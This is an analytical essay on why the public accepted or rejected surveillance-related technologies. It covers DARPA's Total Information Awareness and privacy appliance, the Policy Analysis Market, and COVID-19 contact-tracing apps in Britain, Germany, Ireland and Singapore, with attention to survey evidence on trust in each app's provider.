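1. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine an attack and work out how its planners would have to prepare.
2. The team would list the transactions this preparation required, such as buying plane tickets to scout a target, paying for specialised training or buying materials for a bomb.
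3. Analysts would search for that combination of transactions in databases the government could lawfully use.
4. Software would look for links between the people, places and events they found.
5. Groups of analysts would develop competing explanations and give officials options for preventing an attack.

According to *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004), Poindexter wanted Total Information Awareness to cover records of passport applications, car rentals, airline tickets and credit transactions, as well as education, medical and housing records. Companies held many of these records, and most of the people in them had done nothing suspicious.

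DARPA therefore also paid for research on a "privacy appliance", a separate device that would sit between the analyst and a private database. The device would search the records in response to the analyst's query and return only a general answer. For example, an analyst might learn that three people matched a pattern but need further permission to see their names. Researchers called this selective revelation. Teresa Lunt, who worked on the device at the Palo Alto Research Center, compared it to a firewall, according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program*.

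The device would have three controls. Inference control would block queries whose answers could together identify an ordinary citizen. Access control would release identities only to authorised users. A permanent audit trail would record each search so that analysts could not hide misuse of the data. The designers wanted someone outside the government to operate these controls.

This was a serious attempt to build limits into the technology, but it had gaps. The National Research Council pointed out that protecting several databases separately does not guarantee that the data will stay protected once somebody merges them. It also noted that no such tool addressed the consequences of giving authorised users exactly linked files. Limits on those users would have to come from law and oversight.

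The privacy research was also small and late. DARPA budgeted $3.9 million for it in fiscal 2003. The agency had requested $137.5 million for all the office's projects that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. DARPA planned to install a first TIA prototype by the end of 2002 but did not expect to finish the automatic auditing tools until mid-2006.

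### What the public saw

Poindexter described the programme in a speech in August 2002, but it became controversial only that November. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the conservative columnist William Safire called it a "super-snoop's dream". Critics on the left agreed with him.

The presentation was very poor. The name "Total Information Awareness" suggested that the government wanted to know everything about everyone, and the office promised in its mission statement to counter threats by achieving such awareness. Its logo showed the eye in the pyramid and a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power".

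Poindexter's past was a more substantial problem. He had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1990 a jury convicted him of crimes including lying to Congress. An appeals court overturned the convictions the next year because testimony he had given under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

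Unlike the logo, Poindexter's record was some evidence about the programme. Congress would have to rely on officials to tell it honestly how they used TIA, and he had become famous for deceiving Congress. This was a reason to doubt the safeguards, though not the software. It was a limited reason, because DARPA intended to hand the finished system to other agencies, and Poindexter would not have run it.

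Senior officials' statements about who would use TIA made it reasonable to fear that it would search Americans' records. DARPA emphasised that it wanted to find foreign terrorists, but Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of defense who supervised DARPA, said that the tools would go to "intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement communities" if they proved useful. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, called TIA an "intrusive but perhaps essential capability" that civilians should operate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ACLU (2003) complained of "constantly changing explanations" when it testified about the programme that June.

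### From the new name to the end of funding

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, led the opposition in Congress. In early 2003 Congress passed his amendment, which barred the use of TIA against Americans without congressional approval. The amendment would also cut off funding unless the administration explained within 90 days how well TIA was likely to work and how it would affect privacy.

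Opposition came from both parties. In late 2002, Republican senators Charles Grassley and Chuck Hagel joined Democrat Bill Nelson in raising concerns with the Pentagon's inspector general. The two Republicans were questioning their own party's administration about a counterterrorism programme little more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Party loyalty would have discouraged this, so their doubts were better evidence of a real problem than the same doubts from the administration's usual opponents.

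DARPA delivered its report on 20 May 2003 and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. The agency said the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that it wanted to compile dossiers on citizens. EFF's *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* called the change "purely cosmetic" and compared it to the FBI's decision to rename its Carnivore surveillance tool DCS-1000.

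Renaming the programme did not win back DARPA's critics. *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (Mark, 2003) reports that Wyden was still "deeply concerned" in June. The Senate voted to cut the office's funding that summer. This continued opposition is only weak evidence that the name did not matter, since everyone knew the old name.

EFF raised objections that would have applied no matter who sponsored the program. DARPA had not explained how it would measure whether TIA worked, or how people the system wrongly flagged would find out or clear their names. EFF took little comfort in DARPA's promise not to create one giant database, because one TIA project would let analysts search many databases as if they were one.

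Section 8131 of the 2004 defence appropriations act then banned spending on TIA, its components and any successor. It exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Congress also told DARPA to close Poindexter's office.

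The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) reports that Congress let four research projects continue, three of which had started in TIA. Legislators were therefore willing to fund some of the same software once it had a different sponsor and they had barred its use on Americans. Because they changed both conditions at once, their decision does not show which mattered more.

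### Whether the searches could have worked

Terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting an attack, and that a test correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would catch 990 plotters but also flag about 3 million innocent people, so only about one in 3,000 people flagged would be a plotter. For half of the people flagged to be plotters, the test could flag only about three in every million innocent people.

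TIA's defenders could reply that they wanted to find combinations of linked events and never planned to run one test on everybody. Events that look harmless separately can be a warning when combined. Sniffen reports that Ted Senator, who managed some of the most contentious research, described the task as finding "dangerous groups of needles hidden in stacks of needle pieces".

Combining clues can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose plotters leave three different traces, each of which appears in the records of 99% of plotters and 1% of innocent people. If the traces were unrelated among innocent people, a search for all three would find about 970 plotters and only 300 innocent people.

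It would also help to start with people already under suspicion, as DARPA planned to do in its Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery project. If 100 of 10,000 people with links to known suspects were plotters, the original 99% test would flag 99 plotters and 99 innocent people, a number investigators could handle.

But these traces are often related. A foreign student who is learning to fly may receive money from home and buy a one-way ticket, all for innocent reasons. The calculation also assumes that investigators know which traces plotters leave, and they had few large attacks to learn from. David Jensen, one of the researchers, developed his software on databases of physics papers and films, and used it to predict whether a film would take in more than $2 million in its opening weekend. There are far more films than terrorist attacks to learn from. Jensen acknowledged to Sniffen that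 "high numbers of false positives can result".

Only careful testing could have settled whether linked patterns solved the problem. In May 2003 DARPA told Congress that it was just beginning to test searches for terrorist transactions on artificial data and had no results to report. It called other experiments, in which software filtered foreign intelligence for relevant material, "very impressive", but it classified the details. It never published an evaluation of the pattern searches.

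DARPA also had trouble defining success, since nobody can be sure that a plot exists until afterwards. It planned to count things such as the documents the software processed and the patterns it discovered, but those numbers could rise without anyone becoming safer. One goal was for the patterns to cover at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists, and patterns broad enough to do that might also match millions of innocent people.

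Five years later the National Research Council concluded that using data mining to identify terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to a news story, *Govt. report*. This judgement applies to automated searches whoever runs them, but not to TIA's translation software or the tools that let analysts at different agencies work together. The automated searches were the part of the programme that frightened people, and they had the least evidence behind them. DARPA said that analysts at nine military and intelligence organisations were already trying the prototype, and that the collaboration tools were helping them find experts and reach conclusions faster.

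### Poor presentation and missing safeguards

Robert Popp of DARPA attributed TIA's end to "lots of distortions and misunderstandings", according to Government Executive's *Defense official defends idea of data mining* (2003). He said the agency should have corrected them much more publicly. Jensen told a Pentagon advisory committee that DARPA had done "a rotten job" of explaining its research.

The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, which defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had appointed in response to the controversy, partly agreed. Its members included prominent lawyers and former officials. *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004), the committee's report, called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". The flaws it listed all concerned how TIA looked to outsiders: its perceived insensitivity to privacy, the way DARPA had presented it, and the lack of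 a clear and consistent description.

The committee recommended much more than better publicity. It wanted rules for all the Defense Department's data mining, a privacy officer and a panel of outside advisers, according to Route Fifty's *Defense committee urges data mining framework* (2004). It considered data mining a vital tool against terrorism but warned that searching the records of people who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern version of the general searches the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent. The department would have needed the same rules even if the program had had a trusted director and an unremarkable logo.

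The Pentagon's inspector general found that DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for TIA. Such an assessment explains in writing how a new system will protect personal information. No law required one, but the auditors thought it would have been prudent because DARPA expected the police to use the technology and was already testing it at intelligence agencies.

The auditors also found that Aldridge's office had initially provided little oversight. It brought in experts on policy, privacy and law only after Congress and the public complained. DARPA's three main development contracts did not require the contractors to produce anything on privacy. DARPA had maintained that it was not responsible for planning how to protect privacy once other agencies were using TIA.

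The Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering, answering for Aldridge's office, replied that DARPA had restricted its experiments to intelligence and artificial data, formed review boards and researched privacy safeguards. The auditors did not conclude that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy, and they thought the technology could be valuable. It is also hard to assess a system in detail before anyone has decided who will use it or which records it will search. But Congress was paying for powerful search tools whose limits would be set later by unnamed users, which is a sound reason for a legislature to hesitate even if it trusts the engineers completely.

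DARPA and its contractors were not always careful about the facts either. J. Brian Sharkey, a contractor, told the advisory committee, "We are not mining data on U.S. citizens." The Congressional Research Service had reported in March that DARPA was testing tools at an Army site on data about US persons, which intelligence agencies could lawfully hold. Both statements may be true if "mining" is defined narrowly enough, but that would not have reassured a worried listener.

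### Similar research under other sponsors

TIA was one of many government data-mining programmes. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, identified 199 data-mining efforts, of which 122 used personal information, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). Few became famous. Many had a narrower purpose, such as detecting fraud, so their survival is weak evidence of what would have happened to TIA under another name.

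A closer comparison is the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office inside the NSA's headquarters that sponsored research for the intelligence agencies. In September 2002 it awarded $64 million in contracts for software to find useful information in enormous collections of data. Sniffen reports that at least six of its contractors had also worked on Poindexter's programme. Congress closed Poindexter's office but let ARDA's research continue.

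This comes close to comparing the same measure under two sponsors, and it suggests the sponsor mattered. But ARDA was also much less visible. It had eight technologists, did not appear in the government's official directory and had no frightening name or notorious director. It said it had given its researchers no government or private data, whereas DARPA was already connecting its prototype to working intelligence agencies. Congress may have spared ARDA because it trusted the office more, because the project seemed less dangerous or because few members had heard of it.

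However, the reaction to a plan to screen airline passengers suggests that searching ordinary people's records could provoke strong opposition even without TIA's director, name or logo. The Transportation Security Administration, which had no connection with Poindexter, wanted to check passengers against government and commercial databases in a system called CAPPS II. Congress stopped its funding until auditors had reviewed it, and the government abandoned it in 2004 after a similar argument about privacy.

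### What the rejection changed

Much of the research survived. The National Research Council, drawing on documents obtained by the *National Journal* and on intelligence sources, reported that the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the NSA. The projects were renamed, apparently to conceal what they were, but kept their funding and often the same contracts. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Sniffen that the whole thing looked like "a shell game".

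The Palo Alto Research Center stopped work on the privacy appliance when Congress cut off DARPA's funding. By 2008 nobody had released a prototype, and the council thought nobody was likely to soon.

The council concluded that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions, blocked money for privacy research and weakened the debate over what limits to set. K. A. Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, called the defunding a likely "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties. He argued that an open project under congressional supervision would have produced better rules and better privacy technology.

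Nobody can know whether Taipale was right. The appliance might never have worked, and an agency that had it might have found ways around it. The opponents did win a legal ban on using the surviving tools against Americans at home. But they had defeated only the sponsor they could see, and agencies that were harder to watch still wanted the software. People who distrusted the government's secrecy ended up with a more secret programme and lost the research that might have limited it.

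### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market belonged to the same office but began before the office existed. Hanson recalls in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA in 2000 to fund research on prediction markets. Net Exchange, a small company, won one of the contracts and hired Hanson and a colleague. DARPA put the research under Poindexter in 2002.

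A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays $10 and costs $3.20, the price implies about a 32% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore reflects what many people know. Hanson cites earlier studies in which such markets beat other methods of forecasting weather, printer sales and elections.

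The designers planned to cover eight countries in the Middle East. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast broader figures, including US military casualties and Western deaths and injuries from terrorism. The plan required about a hundred basic markets.

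The market's most original feature was letting traders bet on combinations of events. They could have forecast, for example, how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighbouring countries, and how all of this would affect oil prices. Officials could then have compared policies before choosing one.

Combinations create so many possible bets that a trader may never find someone to take the other side. In a Net Exchange trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over several days. Hanson calls this "a serious failure". The team then developed an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. In laboratory tests of this and other methods, groups of six traders set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to describe every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The automated market maker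 was the most accurate of the methods tested.

The project had budgeted only $50,000 to cover the market maker's expected losses, so the team limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. At those stakes, a terrorist could not have made much money by betting on his own attack. A rich opponent might still have paid to move a price to mislead, and the team ran experiments on that problem from the start.

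### The sample contracts and the cancellation

Senators Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden attacked the market on 28 July 2003. Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate that people would bet on whether someone would assassinate Yasser Arafat, overthrow the king of Jordan or attack Israel with biological weapons. He called the idea "unbelievably stupid" and offensive, and said he had at first thought it was a spoof.

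Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, had put an Arafat assassination and a North Korean missile attack in the faint background of a sample screen on the project's website. They were colourful examples of miscellaneous contracts, which the team had not yet chosen. Dorgan said that trading would begin on 1 October and might eventually involve 10,000 people, but Hanson says that 100 testers would have started on 1 September, each with $100 from the project, and the public on 1 January.

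But the senators had some basis for their claim. The sample screen was on a public, Pentagon-sponsored website, and DARPA had told Congress in May that prediction markets might answer questions such as whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the following year. Someone who read DARPA's description would naturally conclude that the market was meant for such bets.

Dorgan mentioned Poindexter by name, but his argument was about the contracts and would have applied to any agency. He thought it was wrong for the government to sponsor betting on assassinations and absurd to expect useful intelligence from it. Evidence that the market made accurate forecasts would not have resolved the first objection, since a person can believe a forecast and still object to how the government obtained it.

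The market's place in Poindexter's office may have done more to speed the decision. The Senate had already voted to cut the office's funding because of TIA, and Wyden had spent months investigating the program. The Pentagon therefore had little reason to use its remaining influence to defend a small experiment, and it cancelled the market the next day. Poindexter resigned soon afterwards. DARPA had moved the market into his office when it reorganised its projects, and the market would probably have lost its funding anyway when Congress closed the office two months later.

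### What Hanson found in the press

Hanson later tried to measure whether better-informed journalists took a different view of the market. As Econlib (2005) describes the study, independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Hanson compared these scores with six indicators of how informed each piece was:

- whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge of the project
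- how long after the first outcry it appeared
- its length
- whether it was news or opinion
- the prestige of the publication
- how often the publication came out

All six were associated with more favourable coverage. Longer pieces were more favourable, for example, as were later ones and those that mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. Hanson concluded that informed journalists had favoured the market and that public policy had followed uninformed opinion.

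The pattern fits Hanson's explanation, but he had helped design the market and so had a stake in the answer. The indicators are also only rough signs of knowledge. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the market's designers, so an article that mentioned them was likely to include their defence of it. Later articles may have come from writers who were already interested in prediction markets, after everyone else had moved on. One reader of the Econlib page suggested that the delay arose because people need time to think of a rationale for a bad idea.

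Another reader doubted that the market could have opened on time. He asked who would guarantee the payments, how the law would treat winnings and who would settle disputes about whether an event had happened. Hanson replied that the company had delivered other markets as promised and had already made progress on many of these issues. The press study could not resolve this argument, because a journalist who knew the theory of prediction markets well might still know very little about running one.

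The study also does not show whether critics reacted to the contracts or to Poindexter. Hanson would have needed to compare coverage of the same market under different sponsors to show that.

### Later markets under other sponsors

Some later markets closely resembled this one, though none was exactly the same. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, Hanson was a principal architect of DAGGRE and SciCast, which ran between 2010 and 2015 and also let people trade on combinations. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored both. So the US government was willing to pay for Hanson's kind of market again less than ten years after the Pentagon had abandoned one in a day.

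That makes it unlikely that government sponsorship or the basic method doomed the Policy Analysis Market, but it does not show that Poindexter's office was the cause, because the subject matter had also changed. SciCast, for example, asked about science and technology. People are much less likely to object to a bet on a new battery than to a bet on an assassination, whoever the sponsor is.

Commercial exchanges have gone further. In 2005, a reader of the Econlib page noted that one exchange, Tradesports, had already offered contracts on the official US terrorism alert level. Kalshi and Polymarket now run large public markets on political events. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for 80% to 90% of their trades, according to the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*. These companies did not depend on annual funding from Congress, so senators could not end their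 markets by threatening a budget. They also benefited from changes in the law and, in Hanson's view, from the public becoming more relaxed about gambling.

The commercial markets have also shown that it was realistic to worry about insiders betting on political violence. Federal prosecutors allege that an army master sergeant made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the US operation to overthrow Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's market would have given him the same temptation, but its limit of a few tens of dollars per bet would have kept the profit very small.

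## Contact-tracing apps and trust in the provider

A few senators and officials ended the Policy Analysis Market before anyone had traded on it. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps reached the public, and in most democracies people could choose whether to install one. An app could therefore fail even after a government had launched it, if enough people distrusted whoever ran it.

Contact tracing means finding and warning people who have been near someone infectious. Health workers usually do this by interviewing patients, but COVID-19 often spread too fast for them to keep up. According to *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (2020), people could infect others a day or two before they had symptoms, and their contacts became infectious three or four days after exposure. An app could warn those contacts almost immediately, including strangers on a bus whom the patient could not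 name.

### How phones recorded and matched contacts

A phone with a tracing app broadcast a random-looking code over Bluetooth. Nearby phones with the app stored the code and used the signal to estimate how far away the sender was. Germany's Corona-Warn-App, described in *Utilizing Health Behavior Change and Technology Acceptance Models*, changed the code several times an hour, so a stranger could not follow someone around by listening for the same code.

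Each phone kept one record of the codes it had sent and another of the codes it had received. The two designs differed mainly in which record an infected user uploaded.

| | Centralised matching | Decentralised matching |
|---|---|---|
| What an infected user uploads | The codes their phone has heard | The codes their phone has sent, or the keys that generate them |
| Where the matching happens | On a health authority's server | On every other user's phone |
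| What the authority can learn | Which users have been near the infected person | That a user has tested positive, but not whom they met |

In a centralised system, the server identified and alerted the users who had sent the uploaded codes. In a decentralised system, the server sent the infected person's codes to all the phones, and each phone checked whether it had already recorded any of them.

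*Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020) describes the trade-off between centralised and decentralised apps. With a central server, health officials could combine the app with human tracers and use the data for research, but a data breach would expose more sensitive information. Decentralised matching protected privacy better but gave officials less data. Both designs could send a warning, but the centralised one also required users to trust that the authority would not use its record of their contacts for anything else.

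### The dispute of April 2020

European researchers who had been working on a common system split in April 2020 over whether matching should be centralised. Supporters of central matching wanted health authorities to see how the virus was spreading and adjust the alerts. Opponents feared that governments would find other uses for the records, and about 300 academics signed an open letter warning of this. Germany had planned a centralised app but switched to the decentralised design within days of the letter, while France kept central matching.

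Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, had announced on 10 April that they would build contact tracing into their operating systems. Public health agencies could build apps on this system, but it supported only decentralised matching. Apps that didn't use it faced the usual restrictions on Bluetooth, which were especially severe on iPhones when the app was not open on the screen. Governments could still choose a centralised design but would have trouble making it work.

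Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, then abandoned it and built a new one on the Apple-Google system. Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, link the change to technical problems during the trial. The islanders had not rejected the app. The island's epidemic improved markedly after the trial began, according to Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, but the app was only part of a larger testing and tracing programme, and nobody had the data to separate its effect.

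Britain's decision to abandon its centralised app is therefore poor evidence that the app failed because people distrusted the government. Concern about privacy played an indirect part, since it shaped the system that Apple and Google were willing to offer. But the two companies could have blocked a centralised app just as easily if it had come from a provider the public trusted.

### Why uptake mattered so much

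An app can record a contact only if both people use it. If 20% of the population has the app and users are spread evenly, the chance that both people in a random encounter have it is 20% of 20%, or 4%. Doubling uptake to 40% raises the chance to 16%, as The Conversation's *Contact tracing apps* points out.

About 28% of people in England and Wales regularly used the National Health Service (NHS) app in late 2020, according to *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021). Both people in a contact needed the app, so it would have covered about 8% of contacts if users were spread evenly. Uptake of 60% would have covered 36%. Infected users also had to agree to warn their contacts, and 72% did so in this period, which reduces the 8% to less than 6%. In practice, users were spread unevenly, so coverage would have been higher where many people had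 the app and lower elsewhere.

The popular 60% target came from a simulation in which that level of uptake was enough to stop the epidemic, but lower uptake also reduced infections. *Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations* (Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) treated 60% as the level an app needed to be effective, a standard by which the British app was bound to look like a failure.

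The 60% target was also out of reach for reasons unrelated to trust. Wymant and colleagues report that 33.7 million people were old enough to use the app and had a compatible phone. That was about 57% of the population, so Britain would have missed the target even if all of them had installed the app. The 16.5 million regular users were about half of that group. Kendall and colleagues later gave a lower figure of 13.5 million, or 23% of the population, after an update in December 2020 stopped errors in the usage data.

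### Whom people wanted to run the app

Several research teams ran conjoint experiments with imaginary apps that differed in who provided them, how they stored data and what else they offered. The provider was part of the measure itself, as in the experiment on who should have authority over AI rules.

In May 2020, Horvath and colleagues asked 1,504 British adults to choose between apps in five pairs each. Respondents chose a centralised app run by the NHS in 55.9% of the comparisons in which it appeared, a decentralised app in 47.6%, and a centralised app run by the government in 45.9%. They were therefore 10 percentage points more likely to choose a centralised app if the NHS ran it than if the government did. The researchers had expected people to prefer designs that protected privacy.

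Horvath and colleagues also warned some respondents about data breaches before they chose a system, but the warning did not significantly change their preferences. People who trusted the NHS highly were willing to give up more privacy. Those who distrusted it did not clearly favour the decentralised design, as they might have if they had understood it as a way to avoid relying on the provider.

The options did not include a decentralised app run by the NHS, which is what Britain eventually launched. Respondents may have chosen the NHS despite its central server, so the result does not show that the British public preferred central storage.

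Wiertz and colleagues found a similar preference among 2,061 people in Britain in April 2020. Respondents liked an app under the NHS or an independent oversight body, and disliked one under the government or a private technology firm. The researchers estimated adoption at 51.1% for the app they expected the government to launch and 73.5% for the one they recommended. The recommended app put the NHS in charge but also gave people in isolation priority for COVID-19 tests, so the 22-point gap does not measure the effect of the provider alone.

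In the same study, an intrusive app that the researchers nicknamed "Big Brother" scored 54.6%, slightly more than the expected official app, because it came with tests. Respondents even preferred apps that uploaded their location. Their written comments suggest that some wrongly thought tracing could not work without location data.

A German version of the study gave a different ranking. Buder, Dieckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption Rates for Contact Tracing App Configurations in Germany*, surveyed 1,472 people, who most wanted a research institute such as the Robert Koch Institute to run the app, followed by the government, a German technology company and an international one. Government control therefore made the app relatively attractive to Germans, whereas it put British respondents off. Who ran the app accounted for 21.8% of the differences in how much people liked the options,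 compared with 6.0% for whether it stored data on the phone or on a server.

Americans also trusted public bodies more than companies. In Morning Consult's *Agencies Lead Big Tech by Double Digits on Trust* (2020), a poll of 2,200 adults, 54% had at least some trust in federal agencies to build an effective tracing app, compared with 55% for university researchers and 41% for large technology companies. When asked about keeping data secure, 35% trusted the companies, while about half trusted agencies and researchers. It is strange that people doubted technology companies' ability to build an app. Doubts about the companies' motives may have affected people's view of their expertise, or people may have thought that an effective app required medical knowledge.

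People seem to have distinguished between public bodies by their reputations and their jobs, rather than liking or disliking the state in general. The NHS is a public service, and the Robert Koch Institute is a federal agency, although Buder and colleagues offered it as an example of an independent institute. A health service has an obvious reason to find out who is infected, and fewer obvious reasons to misuse that information.

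Engineers argued in April 2020 over where contact-tracing apps should store data, but most survey respondents gave the question little weight. *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles, 2023) reports a study in which 1,521 Americans chose between apps without being told who ran them. Among those not offered money or healthcare, accuracy accounted for 29.4% of the importance of all features and storage location for 8.9%. Ayalon and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people prefer centralised or decentralised apps. Such disagreement would be expected if few people have a firm view on storage and most judge an app by its provider or its usefulness.

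### From intention to installation

Early surveys suggested that voluntary apps would be popular. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in March and April 2020, before any of those countries had an app. About 75% said they would probably or definitely install one. The most common reasons against installing it were fear that the government would use it for surveillance after the epidemic (42%) and fear of hackers (35%).

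People who completely trusted their government were 26 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people with no trust, after allowing for age, country and other differences. This is a correlation, so it does not show that a more trusted provider would have gained that many users. The association with phone habits was even stronger, as people who always carried their phone were 34 points more likely to want the app than those who rarely did.

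Actual uptake was much lower. Ayalon and colleagues report that about a month after launch, 19% of people in Germany, 12% in Italy and 3% in France had adopted their country's app. This order is surprising because the French and Italians had been keener on the idea than the Germans. The survey had also lost many of the people least likely to install anything, as about 40% of those who agreed to take part did not pass a comprehension test on the app's description.

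In December 2020, three months after the British launch, researchers could ask about a real decision. Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues, in *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, surveyed 1,001 people, of whom 49% had the app and 8% had deleted it. Another 13% still intended to download it. The remaining refusers, 264 people, could give more than one reason:

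- 39.8% did not want anyone to track them.
- 30.3% did not think the app would be effective.
- 29.5% did not want to take part in contact tracing in that way.
- 27.3% did not trust the people who had built it.

The last group was 72 people, or about 7% of the sample. If they had all installed the app, uptake in the survey would have risen from 49% to 56%. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between users and non-users. The 7% may be an underestimate, because people who object to tracking may, like Cohen's students, be objecting, without realising it, to whoever would do the tracking.

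In June 2020, before Ireland launched its app, its Department of Health had researchers give a trial version to a national sample, and 821 people installed it. Nearly a fifth of the people surveyed mentioned privacy before anyone raised the subject. Some users saw the standard privacy information and others saw extra assurances. The assurances reduced average concern from 3.1 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale and raised from 84% to 89% the share who gave a phone number for a contact tracer to call.

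People who read the assurances also felt that they understood the app better, but they did no better in a test of what data it used. The government added the assurances to the final app, which had over a million downloads in its first 48 hours, in a country with 3.8 million adults. Nobody launched a version without them, so their effect on downloads is unknown. Trust in the Irish government was also generally high at the time.

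The Irish trial shows that many people who are willing to use an app can end up not using it because of practical problems. Another 388 people in the study did not download the trial app or had technical trouble with it. Only 3% of those who did not download it said they were uncomfortable doing so. Most had problems installing it, partly because the trial version required an extra step.

### Other reasons people stayed away

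An app that protects other people gives its user little in return. Someone who received an alert had already been exposed and might have to stay at home for up to ten days. In one week of July 2021, more than 600,000 people in Britain received one. For a self-employed person, deleting the app could make financial sense, however trustworthy the NHS was.

Uptake of the British app rose when it became more useful. In spring 2021, visitors to some public venues had to leave their contact details, and they could do this easily by scanning a code with the app. Kendall and colleagues report that active users then grew from about 13.5 million to 18 million by early July. The provider and the basic design had not changed. Many of the new users may have wanted only the scanner, since the number of phones with contact tracing switched on never exceeded 13.9 million.

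Slow or scarce tests also weakened the app, because it could not warn anyone until an infected user had a result. Britain did not offer free laboratory tests to contacts without symptoms until spring 2021. In Wiertz and colleagues' survey, only 36% of respondents believed that the government would achieve widespread testing by the end of the first lockdown, and those who doubted it were less likely to want the app. This was also distrust of the provider, but it concerned the government's competence, so a promise to delete data would not have addressed it.

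Frimpong and Helleringer (2021), in *Strategies to increase downloads of COVID–19 exposure notification apps*, offered 394 Americans imaginary apps with various prices and rewards. They estimated that a $100 payment would raise the chance of a download from 46% to 64%. The reward mattered more than twice as much as either privacy or accuracy. But the respondents belonged to a panel whose members take surveys in exchange for gifts, so they may have cared more about money than most people do.

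Smaller rewards had less effect on people who did not want the apps at all. Ayalon and colleagues found that about 12% of respondents refused every app they saw, whether or not the researchers offered gift cards worth up to $20. In German field experiments, payments of €1 to €10 did increase actual installations. Frimpong and Helleringer note that payments in a German experiment raised actual uptake less than stated willingness.

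Support for the British app also fell, and its provider's identity cannot fully explain why. Exley and colleagues followed a panel of smartphone users from October 2020 to December 2021, adding new members halfway through. The share who supported the app fell from 56% to 29%, although it carried the NHS name throughout. Installation stayed at around half of smartphone users for at least the first year, so many people kept an app they no longer supported.

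People with little or no trust in the government's ability to control COVID-19 were much less likely to strongly support the app. The NHS name had not separated it from the government in people's minds. But trust in the government rose and fell over the period, while support for the app mostly declined. Exley and colleagues suggest that people also came to see the app as unreliable or useless. When infections surged in summer 2021, the app responded with a flood of alerts, which newspapers called a "pingdemic" and often treated as a fault in the app. The government then made the app less sensitive, which probably confirmed the impression that it had malfunctioned.

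### Singapore's promise about police access

Singapore launched the first national Bluetooth tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones stored the codes they received from nearby phones, and infected users sent those codes to the health ministry, which could identify whose they were. The government published the protocol and some of the code, according to *Contact Tracing Apps*, and Australia drew heavily on them for its own app.

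Downloads of the app stalled within a couple of months. *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* describes a public argument over whether people were worried about privacy or about the app draining their batteries. The government turned for a time to other methods, such as asking people to scan a code when they entered a building.

In June 2020 Singapore's government said it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and the public reacted angrily. Parliament soon passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes.

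The government had broken its promise about who could use the data, though the Bluetooth codes had worked as intended. No outsider could have discovered the breach by inspecting the published software. The police could use the records because the health ministry could link the codes to people's identities. With the Apple-Google system, no authority would have had a list of contacts to hand over.

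*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* includes interviews with users who trusted the government and users who did not. A 50-year-old woman did not see why the app should track her location but installed it anyway because "I trust that my government knows what they're doing". A 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government mentioned the police disclosure and worried that the app was following her all day. If she thought the app was recording her location, she was wrong, since TraceTogether recorded only which phones were nearby, but she had good reason to doubt what the government said about the data.

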